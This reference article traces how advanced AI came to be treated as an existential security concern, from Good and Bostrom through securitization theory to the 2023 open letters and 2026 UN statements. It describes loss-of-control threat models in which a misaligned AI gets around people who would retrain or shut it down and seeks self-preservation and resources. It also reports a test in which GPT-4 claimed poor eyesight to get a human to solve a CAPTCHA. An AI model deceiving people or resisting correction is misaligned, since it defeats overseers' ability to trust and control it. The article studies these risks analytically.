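# Advanced AI as an existential security concern: from speculation to government policy

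## What it means to call AI an existential security concern

Some researchers, AI developers and government officials believe that advanced artificial intelligence could threaten the survival of a state, or of humanity as a whole. Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and their expected successors. The claim began with a few researchers. In September 2026, company heads presented it to the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic said there that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

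Calling AI an existential security concern involves two claims that are easily confused. The first is that the technology could kill everyone or permanently wreck civilisation. The second, a political claim, is that those who deal with threats to survival (defence ministries, intelligence agencies, heads of government) should give AI priority over ordinary business, perhaps using powers they do not normally have. A person might think AI very dangerous and still want product-safety regulators rather than generals to handle it.

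### Existential risk, and how AI might cause it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about existential risk in the early 2000s, and *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) still starts from the definition he published in 2013. On that definition, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Because the destruction must be permanent, a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. A tyranny that nobody could ever overturn might qualify, even if it killed no one.

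In *Existential security*, the Canadian international relations scholar Nathan Sears (2020) wrote of "anthropogenic existential threats", human-made dangers that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. Unlike Bostrom's definition, this one seems to include a collapse from which people later recover, and it excludes natural threats such as asteroids. AI qualifies under either definition if the harm is large enough. But a minister who calls a threat "existential" without saying more could mean either sense, or only that it threatens the survival of the minister's own country.

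Different routes to disaster would require different levels of AI capability. Two terms for high levels of capability come up often. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary considerably between authors. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, is the easiest route to imagine. Biological weapons are the standard example, and Amodei cited them to the Council, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Making such a weapon takes knowledge, materials and practical skill as well as intent. The worry is that an AI system able to answer expert questions and catch mistakes would supply much of the knowledge, putting mass killing within reach of people who today have only the intent.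 A similar worry applies to cyberattacks on power or water supplies. It is harder to establish whether misuse could be *existential* than whether it is dangerous, because most attacks, even terrible ones, would leave survivors who could rebuild. The case that it could be existential rests largely on engineered pandemics, which *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) singles out among the biological threats to civilisation.

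Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot correct, and it requires no malice on anyone's part. The argument for it has several steps. First, developers build a system whose aims differ from the ones they intended, or they cannot tell whether the aims differ. Second, the system is capable enough to get around the people who would retrain it or switch it off. Third, it has enough access to computers, money or laboratories to do damage on a very large scale. The argument needs all of these steps, so refuting any one is enough to answer it. If systems could also improve themselves, people would have less time to notice the mistake. In a slower version, AI does not rebel but outpaces institutions and makes decisions that people can no longer understand. Sam Altman of OpenAI described something like this to the Council, according to Hürriyet Daily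 News. Loss of control is awkward for a security ministry because there is no enemy to identify, only a machine and the company that built it, which may well be domestic.

Great powers might also go to war over AI, using existing weapons, above all nuclear ones. The mechanism is the security dilemma, in which one state acts to make itself safer, other states cannot tell whether it means to defend or to attack, they take precautions, and everyone ends up less secure (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025). AI would sharpen the dilemma if governments came to believe that whoever first built superintelligence would dominate the rest for good, because a state that expected to lose the race would have a reason to strike before the race ended. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) cites a wargame from the Center for Strategic and International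 Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which players fought a US–Chinese war over Taiwan fifteen times. Three of the fifteen games ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. A wargame is only a structured guess, and this one did not model a conflict over AI. A war over AI could start even if superintelligence is impossible, as long as two governments believe that it is near.

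### National, international and existential security

*Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students from E-International Relations, suggests asking anyone who talks about security three questions: security for whom, from what, and by whom? Most disagreements about AI and security are about "for whom".

In national security, an existential threat is a threat to the existence of the state. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver considered this the core of the idea. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 chapter, he argues that the word "security" cannot be separated from its history, which ties it to the field in which states threaten one another, challenge one another's sovereignty and defend their independence. By his test, a problem belongs in that field if it decides whether the state is "to be or not to be". A state that does not survive cannot deal with any other problem,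 so its leaders claim the right to deal with security before anything else.

International security is about relations among states, above all whether they can avoid major war. The Security Council discussed AI under the heading of international peace and security. States still both need protection and provide it, which is one reason Wæver denied that international security was a separate concept. In his view, there is national security and the wider dynamics it depends on.

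Existential security is the name Sears gave to a policy whose object is the survival of humankind. He set it against national security and also against "human security", a frame that puts the welfare and safety of individual people first. Both, Sears argued, have serious limits when the danger is to everybody at once, and applying the national frame could make such a danger worse. His own framework has an answer for each part of the problem:

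- The survival at stake is that of humankind.
- The threats are those of human making that could end civilisation or the species.
- The protectors are nation states and global political institutions, and they protect by mutual restraint and by building resilience as well as by their capabilities.
- The timeframe runs across generations, so that people not yet born count.

The reasoning behind it is materialist, meaning it starts from what weapons and technologies can physically do. In another paper, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears argued that humanity's "forces of destruction" had outgrown its "modes of protection". War, military force and the balance of power may once have kept some states safe, but he thought that they no longer work against a danger that would destroy every state, and that each state's survival comes to depend on the survival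 of the rest.

Nuclear deterrence is the clearest case of conflict between national and existential security. A nuclear power discourages attack by threatening to retaliate, but there is always a chance that deterrence will fail. A government with a hostile neighbour may find that risk acceptable. For humanity, the risk recurs every year with no end date, and Lewis-Jones argues that this is incompatible with existential security. Yet he also thinks that existential security will make no progress until states see it as part of their own national interest, which in a way it plainly is, since no state would outlive the species. Belfield goes further and says that existential security *is* national security. That seems right about extinction but less helpful about everything short of it. Two governments can agree that nobody wants extinction and still disagree about how much risk a given advantage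 is worth and who should give way first. A government that races a rival to build advanced AI may sincerely believe that it is protecting its people while it raises the danger for everyone, including them.

Sears's framework is weakest on who does the protecting. Humanity has no army or ministry of its own, so protecting it falls to the same states whose rivalry creates much of the danger. Sears went on to write his dissertation about why great powers so often fail to do so.

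### How an issue becomes a security issue

Sears took much of his vocabulary from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Wæver and the British theorist Barry Buzan. Wæver, Buzan and Jaap de Wilde wrote *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the standard statement of securitization theory. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Wæver treated saying "security" as a speech act, the philosophical term for an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. An official who calls a development a security issue moves it into a special category and claims the right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

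Securitization has four main parts: a speaker, a referent object, an audience and an exceptional measure. The speaker (the "securitizing actor" in the literature) presents something as a threat to the survival of the referent object, which is whatever supposedly needs protection. If the audience agrees, its agreement makes possible an exceptional measure that ordinary politics would have blocked or slowed. Until the audience agrees, there is only an attempt, called a "securitizing move". The review article *'Securitization' revisited* quotes the 1998 statement of this condition: "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such".

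Britain's part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq has all four elements. The speaker was the prime minister, Tony Blair, who argued that Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction were too dangerous to leave alone. The referent object was Britain, along with its allies. The exceptional measure was the invasion of a country that had not attacked Britain. There were two audiences, the public and Parliament. Blair never won over the public, but he won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. *'Securitization' revisited* takes this reading from the scholar Paul Roe, who distinguishes the moral support an audience can give from the formal mandate that lets a government act. In the United States, George W. Bush persuaded a majority of the public that Saddam had weapons ready for use, but inspectors found no such stocks after the invasion.

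Iraq also makes plain what the theory cannot do. Scholars who use it study how people come to accept a threat, and they leave open whether the threat is real. Evidence that presidents and intelligence agencies now talk about AI as a danger to survival is, strictly, evidence about presidents and intelligence agencies. It does not vindicate the researchers who said so earlier. (Nor does it debunk them: somebody has to name a real threat too, and people can fail to accept it.)

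A more technical difficulty is that nobody has a good way of telling when an audience has accepted the argument. The 1998 book required only that the argument gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, and several critics in the review complain that this leaves the decisive step undefined. One of them, Jackson, in a study of trafficking in Central Asia, proposed treating a change of policy as the sign of success, but policies change by degrees, and it is unclear how much change is enough. Other scholars have given up the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics, and instead study the practices and instruments that officials routinely use to handle a threat once they have recognised it. That seems a sensible precaution for AI, since a government could come to treat the technology as a security matter through a long series of budget lines and new offices, without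 anyone declaring an emergency.

The original theory was mostly about states, and in 1995 Wæver told colleagues not to stretch the word "security" to cover the whole globe. But by 2009 he and Buzan were writing about "macrosecuritization", meaning securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole. A larger referent object makes the argument more powerful, because human extinction would make every other question irrelevant to everyone, not only to the leaders of one state.

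### Who speaks for humanity

The Copenhagen School never regarded securitization as good in itself. Wæver thought those in power could always use the security label to gain control of an issue, and Critical Legal Thinking records the school's fear that security talk would put the state at the centre and set off escalating responses outside the usual legal and political limits.

Hobson and Corry apply this worry to Sears's framework. Their criticism comes partly from within the field, since Hobson works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of its main institutions. They also credit Sears with being the first to bring an explicit theory of security to the subject. But they doubt his claim that the logic of security stays the same whatever it protects. They argue that this logic developed with the sovereign state, in the era of the Second World War and the Cold War, and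 that it brings habits of emergency powers and of "us and them" wherever it is used. Applying it to the whole planet may therefore import national security practices, along with the unstated assumption that some global authority exists to carry them out.

They also object to the word "humanity". People have defined it differently over time, often to exclude others, and speaking of one vulnerable species hides the fact that some groups produce far more of the danger than others and some are far more exposed to it. They distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is a condition that might allow harm later. Because such conditions are endless, a security policy aimed at risks could spread into almost everything. Their example is Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", which they read as leading towards global surveillance and preventive policing. They fear that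 existential security will become the practice of a "global security elite" working within existing hierarchies.

This argument rests on the history of words and institutions, and its main example is a philosopher's thought experiment rather than any government's programme. Hobson and Corry leave open whether existential security would bring the collective emergency measures that are needed or erode normal politics in the service of a few. Their article does not show that the dangers are small. Dropping humanity as the referent object would also be risky, because governments would probably fall back on national security, which Sears considered the more dangerous frame for threats of this kind.

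Even so, the objection has force, and Sears recognized this before his critics published it. In a 2020 conversation that Belfield recounts, Sears called his own work "guilty of papering-over difference" and asked who defines humanity, and for what ends. Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Altman made a related point to the Security Council, saying that anyone who claims to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else". Altman heads a company that builds these systems, so his remark is hard to take quite at face value, but it suggests checking whether the people who speak for humanity accept any limits on themselves.

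### A yardstick for what governments do

Because scholars cannot agree on when an audience has accepted a threat, the history that follows needs something plainer to measure by. The yardstick below is this reference's own, and none of the authors above proposed it. It consists of four questions about any government:

1. Have officials named the danger?
2. Have they charged a body with it?
3. Have they imposed binding duties or spent money?
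4. Have they negotiated about it with other states?

A government names the danger when someone authorized to speak for it says that advanced AI could threaten the survival of the state or of humanity. Amodei's statement to the Council does not count because he runs a company, and neither does a speech about jobs or misinformation. A government has charged a body with addressing the danger when an office or agency's mandate includes that task, so that a particular official has to answer for it the following year.

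Binding duties are obligations that a company or an agency faces consequences for breaking, which excludes voluntary pledges. Spending counts only where officials tie it to the danger, since governments also spend heavily on AI for reasons unrelated to survival. Negotiation means an exchange between states about what each will do, which excludes a series of speeches at the same event, even when the speakers agree.

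The four questions are not successive stages. A government might fund a testing laboratory before any minister has called the risk "existential", or warn loudly of the danger for years and do nothing else. Even a yes to all four would fall short of securitization in the strict Copenhagen sense, because a duty to file safety reports is ordinary regulation rather than an emergency measure. Each answer also needs a note of the referent object, meaning what the government wants to protect. A government that restricts chip exports to protect its lead over a rival and one that signs a treaty to protect everybody are both taking AI seriously, but they are responding to different concerns.

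## Before November 2022: a concern of a few researchers

The worry that machines might take over is almost as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and, at some stage, to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). But later researchers built on the argument of I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing to break German codes during the Second World War.

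### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most writers date to 1965, began with a hope. He claimed that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. His argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
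2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the argument often omit this condition. The third step follows almost directly from the definition. The fourth is easier to dispute, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, in which case the gains would shrink.

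Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but he was less sure that it would be beneficial. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risk, excerpts a submission in which the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price describes how Good tried to estimate the machine's value. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth 100 thousand million pounds to Britain, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times that, though he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

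In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge complained that Good had described the runaway process without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In a biographical note for an award in 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his earlier claim should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it only after Good's death, so it can hardly have influenced anyone at the time.

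Few people took up the argument. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's argument and write that their employer, the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

### Bostrom's Superintelligence

Until 2014 people could read about the subject only in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalists' books, according to *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's 2015 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic thought, in the view of The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. He split the danger into claims that critics can challenge separately.

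The first claim is about speed. Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Past a "crossover point" the system does most of the work on itself, so optimization power grows along with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is then exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is only linear. The speed of the explosion therefore depends on recalcitrance, which nobody knew how to measure. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought that people should take a fast or moderate one seriously, and that a single project might get far enough ahead to impose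 its goals on the whole world.

Two further claims explain why that would be bad. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same intermediate goals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Together, these claims suggest that a superintelligence with a carelessly specified goal would compete with people for resources and resist correction. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of a machine told to keep humans "safe and happy", which might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

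Brundage collects three objections to the claim about speed. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for having many good mental tools, that innovation in such tools is spread around the world, and that no single project could therefore pull far ahead. The researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves, and found surprisingly little. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, which would make recalcitrance rise sharply. Any of these objections could be right, and each would make a sudden takeover by one machine less likely. None of them addresses the two claims about goals, which would still apply if many companies slowly filled the world with capable systems.

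For a government, the main shortcoming of *Superintelligence* was that it offered little practical guidance, even to a reader persuaded by its argument. Bostrom proposed that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but Brundage found little in the book about which technologies to choose or how to change their pace.

### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015, which led to an open letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), by CSER, the Cambridge centre for existential risk, dates the letter to 11 January and reports that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first signatories. Thousands more people signed later. The names on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial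 Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Stephen Hawking, Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the three founders of DeepMind.

People who disagreed deeply could sign the same letter because its text is mild. Its signatories call for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", say that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", and refer to dangers only as "potential pitfalls", without using the word "extinction". Bengio signed it in the same year that he publicly doubted the intelligence explosion, so a signature is poor evidence of what anyone thought about human survival. Some people still objected, and in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the longer agenda behind the letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) had to deny that their programme was "anti-AI".

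The letter did bring money for research, all of it private. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reports that on 15 January Elon Musk announced a 10 million dollar donation for research grants. Brundage adds that 1.5 million of it was to go towards a centre under Bostrom.

### What governments wrote, 2016 to 2021

Officials in Washington had heard the argument by 2016. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House committee described the intelligence explosion and said that it could leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". But the committee agreed with what it took to be the private-sector consensus, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The report has about a page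 on general AI and its dangers, about two pages on weapons, and a five-page case study on self-driving vehicles and drones.

The committee reasoned that the right policies would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, and fund some longer-term research. This is a better argument than simple dismissal, but it assumes that preparing for a far-off danger mostly means getting good at handling nearby ones. That would be wrong if the far-off danger called for something with no benefit today, such as an agreement between rivals not to race, which takes years to negotiate and which nobody would pursue just to solve current safety problems. The committee still wanted the government to watch for important developments abroad, and it discussed milestones that might show that general AI was approaching.

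President Barack Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quotes. He saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks of general intelligence, but expected later generations to see it coming and work out how to handle it. He told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that comparing AI to mobile computing was absurdly modest. He guessed that officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

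The following July, China's State Council published *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which opened with the "major strategic opportunities" of AI and the wish to build a first-mover advantage. According to China Justice Observer's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), a summary under the plan's Chinese title, China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and generally lead the world by 2030. The planners also wanted AI to stay safe, reliable and controllable. They listed threats to employment, privacy and social stability, and in one phrase proposed international research on "robot alienation". The plan does not mention human extinction, and its passages on risk are short compared with those on industrial targets. Governments and markets abroad noticed China's ambition to lead, according to *AI Policy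 and China* from DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy.

By 2021 competition with China dominated American thinking about AI. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) quotes the commissioners' warning that America's technological predominance, "the backbone of its economic and military power", was under threat. The commissioners wanted domestic chip factories, far more research funding, and armed forces ready to use AI by 2025. They opposed a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, but wanted the United States, Russia and China to commit to keeping nuclear launch decisions in human hands. Their final report treats loss of control mainly as the danger that weapons might accidentally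 escalate a crisis. It focuses on protecting the United States, and the survival of humanity is not a theme.

Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 was mostly about investment, skills and regulation. But in it the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose aims differ from those its makers intended, and the unforeseeable changes it would bring for Britain and the world. Ministers also asked officials to assess long-term AI safety and to work with defence and national security staff on catastrophic risks. By this reference's yardstick, the statement comes close to naming the danger, although "unforeseeable changes" does not say that people might not survive them, and the request to officials is a tentative start on making a body responsible for it. The strategy placed no binding duties on developers and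 began no negotiations with other states. Still, it acknowledged the danger more directly than any of the other three documents.

### What security scholars studied

Most scholars of war and strategy first took up AI as a question about weapons. Since 2014, diplomats had been meeting in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, machines that could select and attack targets without a human decision. This was the only AI danger that states were already discussing as a group, and they argued about the laws of war and human responsibility for killing.

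In 2018 Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, asked how AI would affect the balance of power. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, a general-purpose technology that would strengthen many military activities at once. Its effects would therefore depend on how fast it spread from commercial companies and on which armed forces could reorganize to use it. The danger he saw was falling behind, or a shift in power that set off a conflict.

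Work on nuclear stability came closer to existential risk. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, argued in 2018 that AI might undermine deterrence by 2040. A nuclear state feels safe when it knows that some of its missiles would survive a first strike. If software could find mobile launchers in satellite and sensor data, that state might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and in a crisis it might fire early. That fear could lead it to fire early even if the software did not work.

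Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, gave the warning closest to the researchers' own. In *Technology Roulette* (2018) he argued that military superiority is not the same as security. He warned that armed forces that rush complex, opaque technologies into service will suffer accidents, unexpected interactions and sabotage, and that a rival's accident can hurt everyone. Danzig was writing about many military technologies, including biological ones, and his argument did not depend on superintelligence, which probably made it easier for defence officials to accept.

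In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that talk of an AI race could itself be dangerous. They distinguished the harm of race rhetoric, which encourages haste and discourages cooperation even when nobody is racing, from the harms of a real race and of somebody winning it. In a research agenda published at Oxford the same year, Allan Dafoe tried to bring all these subjects together. He set out questions about where the technology was heading, the politics among companies and states, and what good governance would look like, and he included both great-power war and misaligned machines among the extreme risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recount that Dafoe, in later work with Remco Zwetsloot, added "structural" risks to those of accident and misuse. These are harms that arise because AI changes the situation in which people act, even though no system malfunctions and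 nobody means ill.

Dafoe and Sears were unusual in treating superintelligence and diplomacy as parts of one field. In 2020, Sears proposed a framework in which humanity is what security policy should protect.

### Why extinction stayed at the margin

In submissions to the White House in 2016, representatives of the AI profession told officials not to worry. Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said it was decades away and might never come. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, put doomsday scenarios in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become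 sentient. Nate Soares of MIRI addressed this point in his own submission, where he wrote that the worry was that a system would pursue its programmed goals all too well, which requires no consciousness. But an official with 161 responses to read could understandably have sided with the professional societies.

The worried researchers also asked for very little. Bostrom recommended four research topics, including how to ensure that people could interrupt a learning system that had reasons to resist. Soares advised against broad regulation and suggested incentives for developers to cooperate across companies and countries. MIRI called the resulting report "very promising". In terms of securitization theory, the researchers described a threat to humanity's survival but requested no exceptional measure for an audience to grant. This restraint was reasonable given how little anyone knew about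 what general AI would look like.

Meanwhile, people who studied the social effects of AI had divided into two loose camps. The near-term camp worked on harms already visible, such as biased algorithms, surveillance and the loss of privacy. The long-term camp worked on what much more capable systems might do. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) traces the split partly to standards of evidence. Researchers disagree about how probable a harm must be before it justifies action, and about whether the failures of today's systems are early examples of a future control problem or no evidence about it at all. They also disagree about tactics, since some doubt that policy written now will still apply when the technology and the politics have changed. Stix and Maas think both sides exaggerate these differences.

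Stix and Maas took their remedy from constitutional law: an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical step without agreeing on why it is right. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying disagreement will not end soon but the practical problem is urgent, and Stix and Maas cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. Both camps could, for instance, support testing AI systems before release, one because of discrimination and the other because of loss of control. Stix and Maas warned that the opportunity for such an agreement might pass, as public discussion was shifting towards competition and "arms races".

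Stix and Maas support the proposal with three historical cases. In their account, scientists who worried about recombinant DNA gained influence by setting common standards at Asilomar in 1975, and a fairly united group of experts helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. By contrast, they say, a public quarrel in 2003 reduced nanotechnology to a caricature. Three selected cases cannot prove much, and Stix and Maas concede that AI policy was too young for anyone to judge the effect of its own divisions. Their method works for measures that both camps want, but would do little for one that only the long-term camp wants, such as halting work on a system that has not yet harmed anybody.

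In August 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made another attempt to connect research on AI's present harms with concern about existential threats. They observed that researchers on present harms rarely, if ever, discussed existential threats, and argued that existing AI could raise the risk from other sources, including nuclear war. For example, belief in an AI arms race might discourage safety precautions, obstruct cooperation between states and make a physical conflict more likely. They showed that such a pathway was conceivable, but not that it was probable. The danger they described could arise from AI that governments already had and rivals they already distrusted, without superintelligence.

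## November 2022 to June 2023: new models and warnings from the people who built them

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free. Six months later, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a warning about the risk of human extinction from AI.

### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. OpenAI had offered an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020, but mostly to programmers, and it tended to continue a piece of text rather than follow the instructions in it. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took a newer model and trained it further on people's ratings of its answers. ChatGPT followed plain instructions and took earlier parts of a conversation into account. Someone with no technical knowledge could ask for a letter, ask for it again at half the length,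 and then ask why a piece of computer code kept failing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) compared the technology to autocomplete on a phone, on a much larger scale. The comparison fairly describes how the models produce text, but it is a poor guide to what they can do.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and published its results on exams written for people. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored in about the bottom 10. It reached the 99th percentile on the semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad, up from the 31st, but was still below the 5th percentile in programming contests on the website Codeforces. The bar exam score, the most famous of these, was probably too high. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that the comparison relied on a sitting in which many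 people had already failed the exam once, and that GPT-4 would have placed below the 69th percentile in an ordinary July sitting.

OpenAI had also asked outsiders to look for dangers. Altman testified that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could perform certain actions on its own. The testers found it ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. In one exercise, however, the model claimed to have poor eyesight and so got a hired worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep bots off websites.

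After ChatGPT's release, politicians deciding how seriously to take AI could try it themselves, and many did, where before they had to choose between experts who disagreed. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened with a recording of his own voice, cloned by software, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Senator Amy Klobuchar said that she and her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about queues at a polling station in Minnesota, and that it directed voters to a made-up address. Senator Josh Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet reached the public. He said he did not know whether the technology would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. The official record of the hearing is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

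An hour with ChatGPT gave people good evidence that progress had been faster than most expected, but very little evidence about the later steps of the argument for loss of control, such as whether a more capable system would have aims of its own or could evade the people running it.

### A pause, by agreement or by force

The first of the public warnings came from the Future of Life Institute. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, was more forceful than the mild one it had organized in 2015. Yoshua Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the research institute he founded. The signatories described AI companies as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build minds that not even their creators could reliably control. They asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might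 eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but did not use the word "extinction".

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that others could verify. If the companies did not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The organizers stressed in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on sale. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 early signatories. The total had reached 31,810 by August 2026.

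No leading company paused. The proposal's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was hard to apply because OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT-4 was or how much computing power had gone into it. The signatories also wanted developers to be confident that a system's effects would be positive before building it, and it is difficult to see how anyone could have met that standard in six months. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the date on the letter.

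Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for *TIME* on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, states would shut down the large computer clusters, track every specialized chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Nuclear-armed allies, he wrote, should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

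In the terms of securitization theory, this was the most complete case made that spring. Yudkowsky named a threat, said whose survival was at stake and asked for a measure that no government would consider in ordinary politics. He was describing how states should enforce an agreement, though some readers misread it as an invitation to private violence. His conclusion depends heavily on his near-certainty of disaster. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 or 10 per cent could reasonably decide that bombing a nuclear power's data centres was the greater danger. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007 without starting a wider war, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

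### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. All the systems in this section build on his work on neural networks, and in 2018 he shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. Hinton said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had behaved responsibly. He had once expected AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years or more, but no longer thought it was that far off.

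One of Hinton's reasons was technical. He had come to suspect that digital intelligence was better than biological intelligence because of how it shares knowledge. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and then share it all almost at once, while people pass on what they know slowly, through language. This argument covers how fast machines could learn, but not what they would do with the knowledge.

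Hinton spoke only for himself and asked governments for very little. He told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic" and that people should put a lot of resources into working out how to control the technology. His change of mind was not based on a new experiment, but it carried weight because he had spent his career making these systems work and had no obvious reason to disparage them.

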